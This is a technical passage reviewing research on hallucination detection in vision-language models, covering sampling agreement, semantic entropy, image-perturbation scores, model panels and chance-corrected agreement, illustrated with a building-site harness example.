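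In the same study, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.96 for LLaVA and 0.97 for Qwen2-VL, well above agreement, but only 0.74 for PaliGemma. The classifier needs only one call per question, but it also requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals. The probability the model assigned to its own answer reached an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.55. This is surprising because the agreement rate for a one-word answer is a rough estimate of that probability, so the two should perform about equally well unless the models wrote other text first. The size of agreement's advantage over the model's own probability is uncertain until someone repeats the comparison.

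### Checking a report sentence by sentence

A single score for a whole description doesn't show which claim is doubtful, so *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024), an early method for medical images, scores each sentence separately. A model writes one chest X-ray report at a temperature of 0.1 and several more at a higher temperature. GPT-4 then counts how many of the extra reports support each sentence of the first one. RadFlag flags sentences with too little support as likely hallucinations.

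Radiologists normally list every abnormality but leave many normal findings unstated, and RadFlag uses this convention to interpret omissions. If an extra report doesn't mention an abnormality, RadFlag counts that as evidence against the abnormality, but it doesn't count a report's failure to mention clear lungs as evidence that they are not clear. Descriptions of building sites follow no such convention, though a prompt can create one by telling the model to list every hazard it sees.

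Zhang and colleagues used 300 reports to set the threshold, aiming to keep wrongly flagged sentences to about 5%, and tested it on 208 others. The threshold was six supporting reports for the model MedVersa and four for another model, RaDialog. For MedVersa, 73% of the flagged sentences were hallucinations, but the flags caught only 28% of all hallucinated sentences. The figures for RaDialog were 71% and 24%. The method worked well on statements about medical devices and bones, but for the lungs and heart it flagged about as many true sentences as false ones.

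The researchers also flagged whole reports that contained several flagged sentences. The 57 flagged reports from MedVersa averaged 4.2 hallucinations, and the 151 accepted ones averaged 1.9. The accepted reports therefore contained about 290 hallucinations, more than half of the total. These counts are approximate because GPT-4 also identified the true hallucinations, and it matched clinicians' judgements on 84% of the sentences they checked.

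### Comparing the real image with a distorted one

If a model relies on habit, its samples can agree even when the image gives little support. One way to detect this is to blur or distort the image and see whether the answers change. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering*, built this idea into a score called VASE. The model answers the question several times for lightly altered copies of the image, and several times for a copy with much more noise. After grouping all the answers by meaning, the software combines the two sets of shares, P for the light changes and P′ for the noisy copy:

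Q = softmax((1 + λ)P − λP′)

VASE is the entropy of Q. The number λ, usually 1, sets how much the comparison counts.

Suppose nine of ten answers about the harness are "clipped" and one is "unclipped". Plain semantic entropy is 0.33 regardless of the answers for the noisy copy. If the noisy copy gives the same 9–1 split, VASE is 0.62. If it gives a 5–5 split, the answer seems to depend on visible detail, and VASE falls to 0.45. If every answer for both versions is "clipped", there is only one group, so VASE and plain entropy are both 0.

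The first tests, on two medical question sets and two models, showed a small improvement. One of the conference's reviewers put the gain in AUROC over semantic entropy at no more than 1.3 percentage points. The researchers then extended the method from short answers to whole reports. *UniVRSE* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) splits a report into claims, writes a question for each and calculates the score claim by claim. The table gives the range of AUROC over three medical models of 4 to 7 billion parameters, with ten samples per question.

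| Dataset | RadFlag | Semantic entropy | UniVRSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology questions) | 0.69–0.78 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.74–0.81 |
| SLAKE (radiology questions) | 0.61–0.69 | 0.67–0.70 | 0.68–0.71 |
| Path-VQA (pathology questions) | 0.56–0.62 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.59–0.66 |
| MIMIC-Diff-VQA (chest X-ray questions) | 0.53–0.58 | 0.52–0.58 | 0.52–0.61 |
| CheXpertPlus (chest X-ray reports) | 0.56–0.58 | 0.57–0.60 | 0.59–0.63 |
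| IU-Xray (chest X-ray reports) | 0.56–0.74 | 0.58–0.80 | 0.63–0.82 |

UniVRSE beat semantic entropy in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points, but the differences between datasets were much larger. For MedGemma, one of the three models, all three scores were close to guessing on MIMIC-Diff-VQA, so a method that works on one set of images may be nearly useless on another.

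A newer method, from *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), drops the heavily distorted copy and draws each of ten samples from a copy of the image with a little random noise. In one example, the picture shows a bag, but every sample drawn without noise is "pouch", so the entropy is low. With noise, the answers include "pouch", "bag" and "pocket". On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need general knowledge, adding noise raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.70 to 0.76 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.75 to 0.79 for Qwen3-VL, with the same number of model calls.

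Light changes to the image don't always help. In a test of UniVRSE's parts with MedGemma on VQA-RAD, small crops, rotations and brightness changes had almost no effect on their own, while the comparison with a distorted copy raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.74, and the two together raised it to 0.76. Rewording the question is a weaker substitute for changing the image. When Huy and colleagues varied both, the answers grouped more by wording than by image, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from how the question was phrased.

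### Samples, prompts and grouping

The choice of score matters less than it may seem. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) compared semantic entropy, RadFlag and VASE under the same conditions on VQA-RAD and on 500 questions about images from inside the digestive tract. RadFlag here is the share of samples that differ in meaning from a low-temperature answer. The table shows AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VQA-RAD, with an ordinary prompt and samples grouped by entailment.

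| Samples | Semantic entropy | RadFlag | VASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Entropy is always 0 with a single sample, so it can't give a warning. The other two scores can still compare that sample with another answer, either the low-temperature one or one about a noisy copy of the image. VASE needs an equal number of noisy samples in addition to those listed in the table. Gautam and colleagues recommend 10 to 15 samples, but five already give most of the benefit. With five or more samples, the simple count of differing answers performed within about 0.01 of the more elaborate scores.

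The choice of model made a larger difference. On the digestive tract images, semantic entropy reached 0.87 for Qwen2.5-VL, 0.79 for LLaVA-Med and 0.63 for MedGemma with the same prompt and grouping method. A warning that works for one model therefore may not work for its replacement.

Prompts that asked for a full sentence generally gave the weakest warnings. With ten samples from Qwen2.5-VL on VQA-RAD, semantic entropy reached 0.76 for minimal labels and 0.71 for one-sentence answers. Sentences are harder to group because they can differ in more ways unrelated to the question.

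Gautam and colleagues also compared grouping by entailment with grouping by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Embeddings require less computation, with one model call per answer instead of one per ordered pair, but someone has to choose how similar two answers must be to be grouped together. Neither method was better overall. Embeddings raised VASE from 0.53 to 0.69 for short labels from MedGemma on the digestive-tract images, but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.71 for Qwen2.5-VL on VQA-RAD with an ordinary prompt.

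The researchers advise adding the question to short answers before grouping them, since "yes" means little alone. But in their own tests with embeddings, adding the question to Qwen2.5-VL's short labels on VQA-RAD lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.78 to 0.65. The tests relied on a single language model to identify wrong answers, so small differences between set-ups may not be real.

### Choosing an abstention threshold

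A team sets an entropy threshold and withholds every answer above it. Lowering the threshold reduces coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, and usually reduces the error rate among those answers.

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, measured this trade-off on 706 radiology questions. They sampled two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, 15 times per question at a temperature of 1. If the entropy was low enough, the system kept a separate answer generated at a temperature of 0.1. The two entropy thresholds, 0.6 and 0.3, are in base-10 units (1.38 and 0.69 nats), so a 6–3–1 split would pass the first but not the second.

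| Model and threshold | Questions answered | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 706 (100%) | 51.7% | 341 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, 0.6 | 499 (71%) | 65.9% | 170 | 36 |
| GPT-4o, 0.3 | 334 (47%) | 76.3% | 79 | 110 |
| GPT-4.1, none | 706 (100%) | 54.8% | 319 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.6 | 626 (89%) | 60.4% | 248 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.3 | 499 (71%) | 68.3% | 158 | 46 |

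Two of these accuracies, 65.9% and 68.3%, come from adding up the paper's results for its two datasets. They do not match the paper's own combined figures of 62.9% and 63.8%.

For GPT-4o, the stricter threshold removed more than three quarters of the wrong answers, but it also withheld 110 right ones and left more than half of the questions for someone else to answer. The same threshold kept far more of GPT-4.1's answers because that model's samples varied less. The two models were about equally accurate at the same coverage of 499 questions, but they needed different thresholds to reach it.

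Part of the gain came from withholding answers to most questions about abnormalities. On the 500 questions of the larger dataset, the strict threshold raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 59.0% to 79.0%, but the filter withheld answers to 114 of the 125 abnormality questions. On the other questions, which asked about the type of scan, the viewing plane and the organ, accuracy rose only from 74.1% to 80.6%. A team that cares most about abnormalities would get little from this filter. GPT-4.1 still answered 31 abnormality questions and got only three right.

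Grouping the answers cost more than sampling them. Wienholt and colleagues put the total at about $0.72 per question, of which $0.61 went to comparing pairs of answers. Fixed labels avoid this cost because ordinary software can check whether two labels match.

A team has to set thresholds using labelled examples similar to the images it will apply them to. Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, chose thresholds on separate data for agreement among ten samples, then measured how often the decision whether to trust an answer was correct. For LLaVA-1.5 on Dyn-VQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, it was correct 90% of the time. But the model got about 90% of those questions wrong, so a rule that never trusted it would have done about as well. Before adopting a threshold, a team should compare it with accepting every answer and with accepting none.

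When reviewers can check only a fixed number of images, the team can skip the threshold and send them the images with the lowest agreement first. With five samples and a yes/no label, agreement can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, so many images will tie. More samples would allow a finer ranking.

### Keeping the agreement rate with the answer

If a database stores only the final label, users who later need a different agreement threshold have to run all the samples again. A search tool can accept "in place" on three votes out of five, since a wrong result wastes only a few seconds, but a safety check may need a person to review any split vote. Each claim in a merged description should have its own agreement rate, because five descriptions can agree on the scaffold and disagree on the ladder. The record should also include the number of samples, the temperature and the model version, since these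 affect how much weight a rate deserves.

Software should calculate how often the samples agree, because a reconciling model may miscount, and a model asked how sure it is can badly overstate its confidence. When Ding and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL in a second message whether its answers on Dyn-VQA were right, it wrongly endorsed its answer on 67% of the questions and wrongly doubted it on 0.2%. Its judgement was much better when it stated its confidence together with the answer. That judgement was correct 76% of the time, compared with 54% for agreement among samples. Stated confidence can therefore be useful, but a team has to test the exact wording of the prompt.

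A label with an agreement rate of 0.8 may be right more or less than 80% of the time. The team can measure how often labels are right at each agreement rate on a few hundred images with known labels. The result is an average over many images, so it can be high even if the model makes the same mistake in every sample for some of them. The label "in place" for the worker with the unclipped harness has an agreement rate of 1.0 and an entropy of 0, so no threshold on either score would send that photograph to a person.

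## Errors that every sample repeats

No check based on agreement catches the harness error, so the procedure's usefulness depends on how common such errors are and whether anything else can catch them. Most of the measurements come from text-only models and from small VLMs that answer yes/no questions.

### Self-consistent errors in text-only models

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors by drawing 15 samples at temperature 0.5 for each question that a model got wrong at temperature zero. Requiring all 15 samples to match the first answer in meaning still lets through some errors that vary between samples, because a model that gives a different answer 10% of the time will produce 15 matching samples about one time in five.

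Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters on science questions (SciQ) and general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA). Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a large model's mistakes, and a check based on agreement between samples misses a larger share of those mistakes. The study leaves the causes open. Perhaps larger models are more certain of their answers, so that when a small model's answers to a question vary, a larger model consistently gives either the right answer or a wrong one.

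They also measured how well several scores separate wrong answers from right ones, first using only wrong answers that varied across samples and then using only self-consistent ones. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

| Score | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own rating of its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
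| Probe of the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus a probe of a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy's score fell almost by definition. If every wrong answer has an entropy of 0, no right answer can have a lower one, so each pair of a wrong and a right answer is at best a tie and the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. The drops in the other rows are more informative because those scores do not depend on how much the samples differ.

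A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, like the one that Mann and colleagues used. Tan and colleagues added a second probe that reads the activations of another model, the verifier, while it processes the same question and the first model's answer. They combined the two scores as

score = (1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂

where s₁ comes from the answering model, s₂ from the verifier, and λ is the value that worked best on separate data. Across four models and both question sets, the second probe raised AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.015 to 0.08.

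Large verifiers helped most. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the first probe alone scored 0.825. Adding a Llama verifier raised this to 0.845 with 3 billion parameters and 0.879 with 70 billion. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen verifier, the best λ was 1, so the answering model's own activations added nothing. The method needs only one pass through the verifier, but it requires labelled answers and access to both models' internals.

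Tan and colleagues used a second model because self-consistent errors seemed to differ between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of a second model, since Llama-3.1-70B is five times as large and probably knew many of the answers.

### Confident answers without the image

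A simple way to check whether a VLM's answer depends on the picture is to remove the picture. Wu, Liu and colleagues did this in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026), testing seven models of roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters on yes/no questions from three medical datasets. They use the term "stable wrongness" for wrong answers that stay confident and repeatable even when the image is missing or belongs to another patient. The table gives averages over the 21 combinations of model and dataset. Confidence is the probability of the chosen answer.

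| Input | Accuracy | Confidence | Same answer as with the real image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 76% | 0.87 | 100% |
| No image | 54% | 0.79 | 60% |
| Black image | 54% | 0.79 | 57% |
| Another patient's image | 56% | 0.90 | 62% |

Without the image, the models did little better than guessing, but their confidence barely dropped. Their confidence was higher with another patient's image than with the right one. A confidence of 0.9 therefore doesn't indicate that a model has found the relevant evidence in the image.

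The match rate of about 60% in the last column is less alarming than it looks. With only two possible answers, about half would match by chance even if the answers with and without the image were unrelated. The rate means that the image influenced many answers, but it doesn't show which matching answers ignored the image and which matched by chance.

On the same questions, the entropy of repeated samples had an average AUROC of 0.555 for finding errors, close to guessing. Asking the models whether their answers were true did somewhat better, at 0.616. Wu and colleagues attribute sampling's weak result to shortcuts that produce the same wrong answer every time, such as a habit of answering "no" to a certain kind of question. They do not report how many errors recurred in every sample, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

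### Measuring how much an answer depends on the image

Wu and colleagues propose a test called Counterfactual Answer Sensitivity (CAS). The model first answers with the real image. The software then asks the same question with no image, a black image, a noisy image and a blurred one, and records how the probabilities of "yes" and "no" change. The most useful measurement is the change in the chosen answer's lead over the other one:

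b = ln(p′ / q′) − ln(p / q)

Here p and q are the probabilities of the chosen answer and the other answer with the real image, and p′ and q′ are the same probabilities with an altered image. Suppose a model calls the harness "clipped" with a probability of 0.95. If removing the photograph lowers this probability to 0.60, b is −2.5, and the photograph contributed a lot to the answer. If the probability falls only to 0.93, b is −0.4, and the model would have been almost as likely to give the same answer without the photograph.

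CAS summarises these and related measurements in nine numbers and uses logistic regression to estimate the risk of error from them. Its average AUROC was 0.736, compared with 0.586 for the best of three rival scores that combine agreement among samples with other signals. A team that needed to keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 10% could accept an average of 50% of answers using CAS, compared with 14% using sampling entropy.

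The comparison favours CAS because its regression learns from answers already marked right or wrong, while sampling entropy uses no labels. Wu and colleagues scored each answer with a regression that had not seen it, but the training answers came from the same model and dataset. A team with a new model or a new kind of image would need its own labelled errors. CAS scored higher in all 21 combinations, but in seven of them the 95% confidence interval for the gain included zero. Those seven include all three MedGemma combinations. One of the datasets had only 64 questions per model.

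Checking only whether the answer changes without the image works much less well than measuring one answer's lead over the other (AUROC 0.538 versus 0.711). A model can keep the right answer without the image because the right answer is also the usual one. CAS therefore needs the probabilities of both answers, which not every commercial service provides. Wu and colleagues limit their claims to yes/no questions.

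### Steady under rewording, unaffected by the image

A model's answers can even become more repeatable as it relies less on the picture. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked yes/no questions about chest X-rays, each in its original wording and five variants. They also asked the original question without the X-ray. They labeled an answer "dangerous" if it stayed the same across all six wordings and without the image. The study tested rewording rather than repeated sampling, with a single deterministic pass for each input.

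One study tested five versions of two medical models on two datasets. Across the ten combinations, the models whose answers changed least when questions were reworded tended to give the most "dangerous" answers, with a correlation of −0.89. At the extreme, LLaVA-Rad changed its answer on only 1.5% of reworded PadChest questions, and 98.5% of its answers on that dataset were "dangerous".

Part of this correlation is built into the definitions, because an answer that changes under rewording cannot count as "dangerous". A fairer comparison includes every answer that stayed the same without the image, even if it changed under rewording. The correlation calculated this way from the paper's counts is about −0.83, so the pattern remains, although ten combinations of five related models are a small sample.

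Training can push a model in this direction. Sadanandan and Behzadan fine-tuned MedGemma to give the same answer when a question is reworded, once by adjusting a few of its layers and once by adjusting all of them. The table gives results on 98 questions with about equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

| Version of MedGemma | Answer changed under rewording | Answer unaffected by removing the image |
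|---|---|---|
| Original | 43% | 55% |
| A few layers tuned | 20% | 65% |
| All layers tuned | 4% | 81% |

Relying less on the image may be the easiest way for a model to give the same answer to every wording of a question. This is not inevitable, since similar training made LLaVA-Rad's answers on PadChest less consistent but more dependent on the image.

The word "dangerous" overstates what the test can establish about a single answer. In PadChest, 81% of the correct answers are "yes". A model that read every X-ray correctly, but said "yes" whenever it had no image, would give the same answer with and without the image on 81% of the questions. Many of the "dangerous" answers were right, including 99.6% of those from one version of MedGemma.

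These errors mainly affect unusual cases. When most patients have a finding, a model that answers "yes" for almost everyone is usually right, but it is wrong about the patients without the finding. Neither its confidence nor its consistency across samples shows which answers are wrong. Similarly, if nearly all harnesses in a collection of building-site images are clipped, a model that always answers "clipped" has high accuracy and perfect agreement across samples, but it is useless as a safety check because it never detects an unclipped harness.

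The manager can run the same check on a few hundred photographs by asking about each harness with and without the image. The results are most useful taken together, especially for photographs that show a fault. If the model answers "clipped" for those too, with nearly the same probability whether or not it has the image, high agreement on the other photographs doesn't show that its answers there are correct.

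### Why the same error comes back

Every sample starts from the same visual tokens, because the encoder normally makes no random choices. If the encoder loses a harness clip when it averages patches together, the clip will be missing from every sample, however many are drawn.

However, loss in the encoder does not seem to be the main cause. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) traced evidence about objects and their colours, materials and shapes through the layers of two open models, using more than 6,000 images. They estimate that the model had encoded the evidence but did not use it successfully in 84% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with cautious lower bounds of 78% and 61%. The remaining errors would be failures to encode the evidence.

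Learned expectations are one reason a model may not use what it has encoded. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested this with altered pictures of familiar things. In the most striking result, a model answered "4 legs" for 99.4% of the pictures of five-legged animals. The encoders had captured enough information to count the legs, but accuracy fell to 50% as that information passed through the language model. It fell only to 66% for counts of abstract shapes, where the models had no such expectations. *CounterCount* (2026) tests the same conflict between expectation and image on a larger scale, with wrong numbers of parts such as ears and wheels.

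The expectation that a harness is clipped on may similarly affect every description of a worker wearing one on a scaffold. Photographs of such workers usually show the harness in proper use, and their captions rarely mention the clip.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured how often models fail to respond to the part of the picture that matters. He blurred the region that a question asks about and compared the model's probabilities for its next word before and after. With x for the image, x′ for the blurred image and q for the question, the measure is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical:

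VSI = KL( f(· | x, q) ‖ f(· | x′, q) )

In six open models and three sets of questions, the blur left the probabilities nearly unchanged for 40% to 97% of the questions.

Zhang then examined 83 images on which the blur had hardly affected one of the models. A simple classifier using the output of each model's encoder could tell blurred images from clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' top answers changed on only 2% to 11% of the images. This supports the view that information gets lost after the encoder. It is weaker evidence about fine detail, because noticing a blur is easier than telling whether a clip is closed.

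Answers that are insensitive to the blur are not always wrong. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of the questions in the least sensitive fifth and on none in the most sensitive fifth. On another test the pattern reversed, with an error rate of 15% in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive. In some of the least sensitive cases, though, three models all gave wrong answers with more than 99% confidence, so repeated samples would almost never disagree.

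Misleading inputs can also cause repeated errors, because every sample receives them. The question "How is the worker's harness attached?" implies that it is attached, so all five samples start from that premise. Some misleading inputs are deliberate. Those in *VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still deceived models in 35% to 77% of cases after a downstream review, depending on the set-up. Neutral questions help with accidental ones, but deliberate ones require evidence from outside the input, such as a second photograph from a known source.

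### Panels of different models

A different model has different weights, and often a different encoder and training data, so it may not repeat the first model's mistakes. Researchers have used panels of different models to estimate uncertainty, choose among descriptions and mark errors in existing text.

Yu, Jalaian and Bastian (2026), in *SCoOP*, combine several models' answers to multiple-choice questions about images. Each model k answers several times, which gives a share pₖ(a) for each option a and an entropy Hₖ. The method gives more weight to models whose samples vary less:

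wₖ = (1/Hₖ) / Σⱼ (1/Hⱼ) and p(a) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(a)

The option with the highest p(a) is the panel's answer, and the entropy of the combined shares is its uncertainty.

On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, SCoOP's uncertainty score had an AUROC of 0.866 for finding wrong answers from panels of three models with 72 to 78 billion parameters each. Single models averaged 0.789, and a plain vote among the three scored 0.757. Three votes can split in only a few ways, so a plain vote produces many tied scores, while SCoOP also uses the spread within each model's samples. SCoOP's answers were about as accurate as the plain vote's, at 71.9% and 71.1%. On two harder tests where every model was right less than half the time, SCoOP's AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67.

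SCoOP's weights can favor the wrong answer when one model makes the same mistake in nearly every sample. Suppose the first of three models labels the harness "clipped" in nine of ten samples, while the second and third correctly choose "unclipped" in seven and eight of ten. Their entropies are 0.33, 0.61 and 0.50, so the first model gets 46% of the weight, and "clipped" wins with a combined score of 0.55. If the first model gave the wrong label all ten times, its entropy would be 0 and the formula, taken literally, would give it all the weight. A plain vote among the three models would return "unclipped" in both cases.

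*A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Long, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find the free-text caption closest to what the others have in common. The method turns each caption into an embedding, stacks the embeddings in a matrix M, and splits M into R + E, where R keeps the few main patterns that account for 95% of the variation and E holds the rest. It then selects the caption with the smallest row in E. This final step is fast because no model has to read or rewrite anything.

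Long and colleagues tested it on 300 street scenes with three small models. They shrank the images and used a temperature of 0.7 to provoke more hallucinations. The table gives the share of chosen captions that were free of hallucinations.

| Source of the captions | One caption | Chosen from ten |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 71% | 78% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 73% |
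| All three models | – | 87% |

Ten captions from one model improved the result by 1 to 7 percentage points, and ten from three models did better than those from any single model. When the models debated, revising their captions after reading one another's, they reached 79% to 82% but took at least twice as long. The measure ignores omissions, so a short caption such as "several cars are parked along the street" can score perfectly even if it leaves out a pedestrian. Long and colleagues also note that neither method can correct the error when all the models hallucinate the same object.

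The third kind of panel checks text that already exists. In *SHROOM-Visions*, a 2026 competition, teams marked the hallucinated parts of VLM answers in four languages. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) used five judges from four model families and gave each judge the image. Four were trained on examples marked by people, and the fifth received a few such examples in its prompt. The system labelled a character as hallucinated if at least two judges had marked it. It came first in French, Italian and Chinese and second in English.

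On a separate test set, the panel's scores correlated with human markings at 0.46 to 0.54, depending on the language. The best single judge in each language reached 0.43 to 0.52. Requiring three votes instead of two made the results worse. More judges also tended to mark the passages that more people had marked. Where all five judges marked a character, an average of 2.1 of the three human annotators had marked it too, compared with 0.1 where no judge did.

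Most of the text belongs to that last group, however, so its small average still adds up to many marks. By the paper's counts, about 45% of all human marks fell on characters that no judge had marked, and about 70% on characters with fewer than two votes. Many of these marks came from only one annotator and may be debatable, so the panel did not necessarily miss 70% of the real errors. Even so, five judges leaving a passage unmarked is only weak evidence that it is correct.

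### How far different models share errors

A panel works best if its members fail on different images, but several measurements suggest that they often fail on the same ones. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 VLMs from eight families on three large sets of image questions. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, the average correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Bugaud estimates that the 17 models were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, depending on the question set.

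A standard formula from survey statistics shows why adding models helps so little. If n voters have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five models from one family, with ρ = 0.67, are worth 1.4, and five from different families, with ρ = 0.53, are worth 1.6. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.9. This calculation is stricter than Bugaud's, which uses the whole pattern of correlations, but both leave only a small benefit from large panels.

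Models that share an error can outvote one that is right. In a weighted vote of 17 models, the majority was wrong on 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions while the best single model was right. The vote scored 86.7% on VQAv2, compared with 86.3% for the best model alone. It scored 3 percentage points higher than the best model on questions about text in images, and 0.2 points lower on GQA, which tests reasoning about how objects relate.

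Giving each family one vote stops a large family from dominating. This recovered 18% to 26% of the questions on which the majority had outvoted the best model, but it also gave weak families more influence. Total accuracy fell slightly on two of the three sets and rose slightly on the third. A panel of eight models, the best from each family, came within 0.1 points of all 17 on VQAv2 and matched them on GQA. A second model from the same family is therefore usually not worth buying, though the extra models added 0.7 points on questions about text in images.

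Zhang's blurring test supports the same conclusion. When one model hardly responded to the blurring of an image, other models tended to hardly respond either. The average rank correlation between models was 0.40, with 0.51 within families and 0.37 between them. However, *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, the correlations between models' errors were low across different architectures and high only within the same architecture. The results may differ because questions from many subjects bring out differences in what the models know, while a blurry or unusual photograph is hard for all of them.

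Text-only models share errors too:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. Two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.
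- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

These results can be consistent with Tan and colleagues' much lower overlap of 9.6% because the two measures differ. Suppose one model makes 100 self-consistent errors, and a second model answers 70 of those questions correctly. If the second model makes the same mistake as the first on 26 of the other 30, the two agree on 87% of their joint errors. If only ten of those 26 mistakes recur in all of the second model's samples, the overlap by Tan and colleagues' measure is 10%. In this example the second model is a useful check, mainly because it is usually right where the first is wrong.

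A team choosing a second model needs to know how often it is right on the images that the first model gets wrong in every sample. Measuring this takes a set of labelled images with enough of those errors, including the faults that matter most. If the second model labels 60 of 100 such images correctly, its labels will differ from the first model's on those 60 and the team can send them to a person, but the other 40 will still pass as unanimous.

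## How reliable the labels are where safety depends on them

Before relying on a vote that labels a harness "in place", the site manager needs to know whether the model gives the same label again, whether other models give it too, and whether a qualified safety inspector would agree. Repeated sampling measures only the first of these. A model can give the same label every time even when other models give a different one, and a whole panel of models can give a label that the inspector would reject.

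### Agreement corrected for chance

When one label is very common, raters agree often even if they pay no attention to the images. Suppose two raters, who could be two people, two models or two runs of one model, label 100 photographs of harnesses. Both choose "in place" for 90 photographs and "missing" for 2. They disagree on the other 8, and each chooses "missing" for 4 of those. They agree on 92% of the photographs, but two raters who assigned labels at random in the same proportions, 94% "in place" and 6% "missing", would agree on 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7%.

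Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. In the example it is 0.29. If the raters still agreed on 92 photographs, but 46 of those were "in place" and 46 were "missing", kappa would be 0.84.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For scores on a scale, weighted kappa takes the size of each disagreement into account. The quadratic version is

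κ = 1 − Σᵢⱼ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

where Oᵢⱼ is the share of items that one rater scores i and the other scores j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. A disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one point.

In the example with the common label, the kappa of 0.29 depends on the ten photographs that at least one rater labelled "missing", so a few different answers would change it a lot. Kappa also measures agreement rather than accuracy, so two runs that make the same mistakes have a kappa of 1.

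### Social values in news and posts

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MAVEN*, compared repeated runs, different models and people on one labelling task. Three VLMs scored 1,157 image-and-text items, mostly from news and social media, on six values, such as peace and freedom. The scores ran from −2 (strongly violates the value) to +2 (strongly supports it). Each model scored every item three times, and the majority of the nine scores became the provisional label. Eight people then checked all the items.

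| Raters compared | Average weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Three runs of GLM-4.5V | 0.64 |
| Three runs of Doubao-Seed-1.6-V | 0.70 |
| Three runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 |
| The three models, each represented by its majority score | 0.52 |
| Eight people, on 600 of the items | 0.89 |

Repeated runs of the same model agreed more than different models did, so three matching runs of one model would have made its labels look more reliable than they were. The people agreed most, which suggests that the task has fairly clear answers and that ambiguity alone doesn't explain the differences between the models.

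A model's consistency across its own runs was also a poor guide to how well it matched the final human-checked labels. Gemini was the most consistent, but its weighted kappa with those labels was 0.65, below the 0.69 of GLM-4.5V, the least consistent model. All three models had helped produce the labels, so both figures are probably somewhat too high.

The scores for democracy show why raw agreement can mislead. The three models gave the same score on 75% of the items, the highest share for any of the six values, but their weighted kappa was the lowest, at 0.35. This is probably because most of the items have little to do with democracy and get a score of 0.

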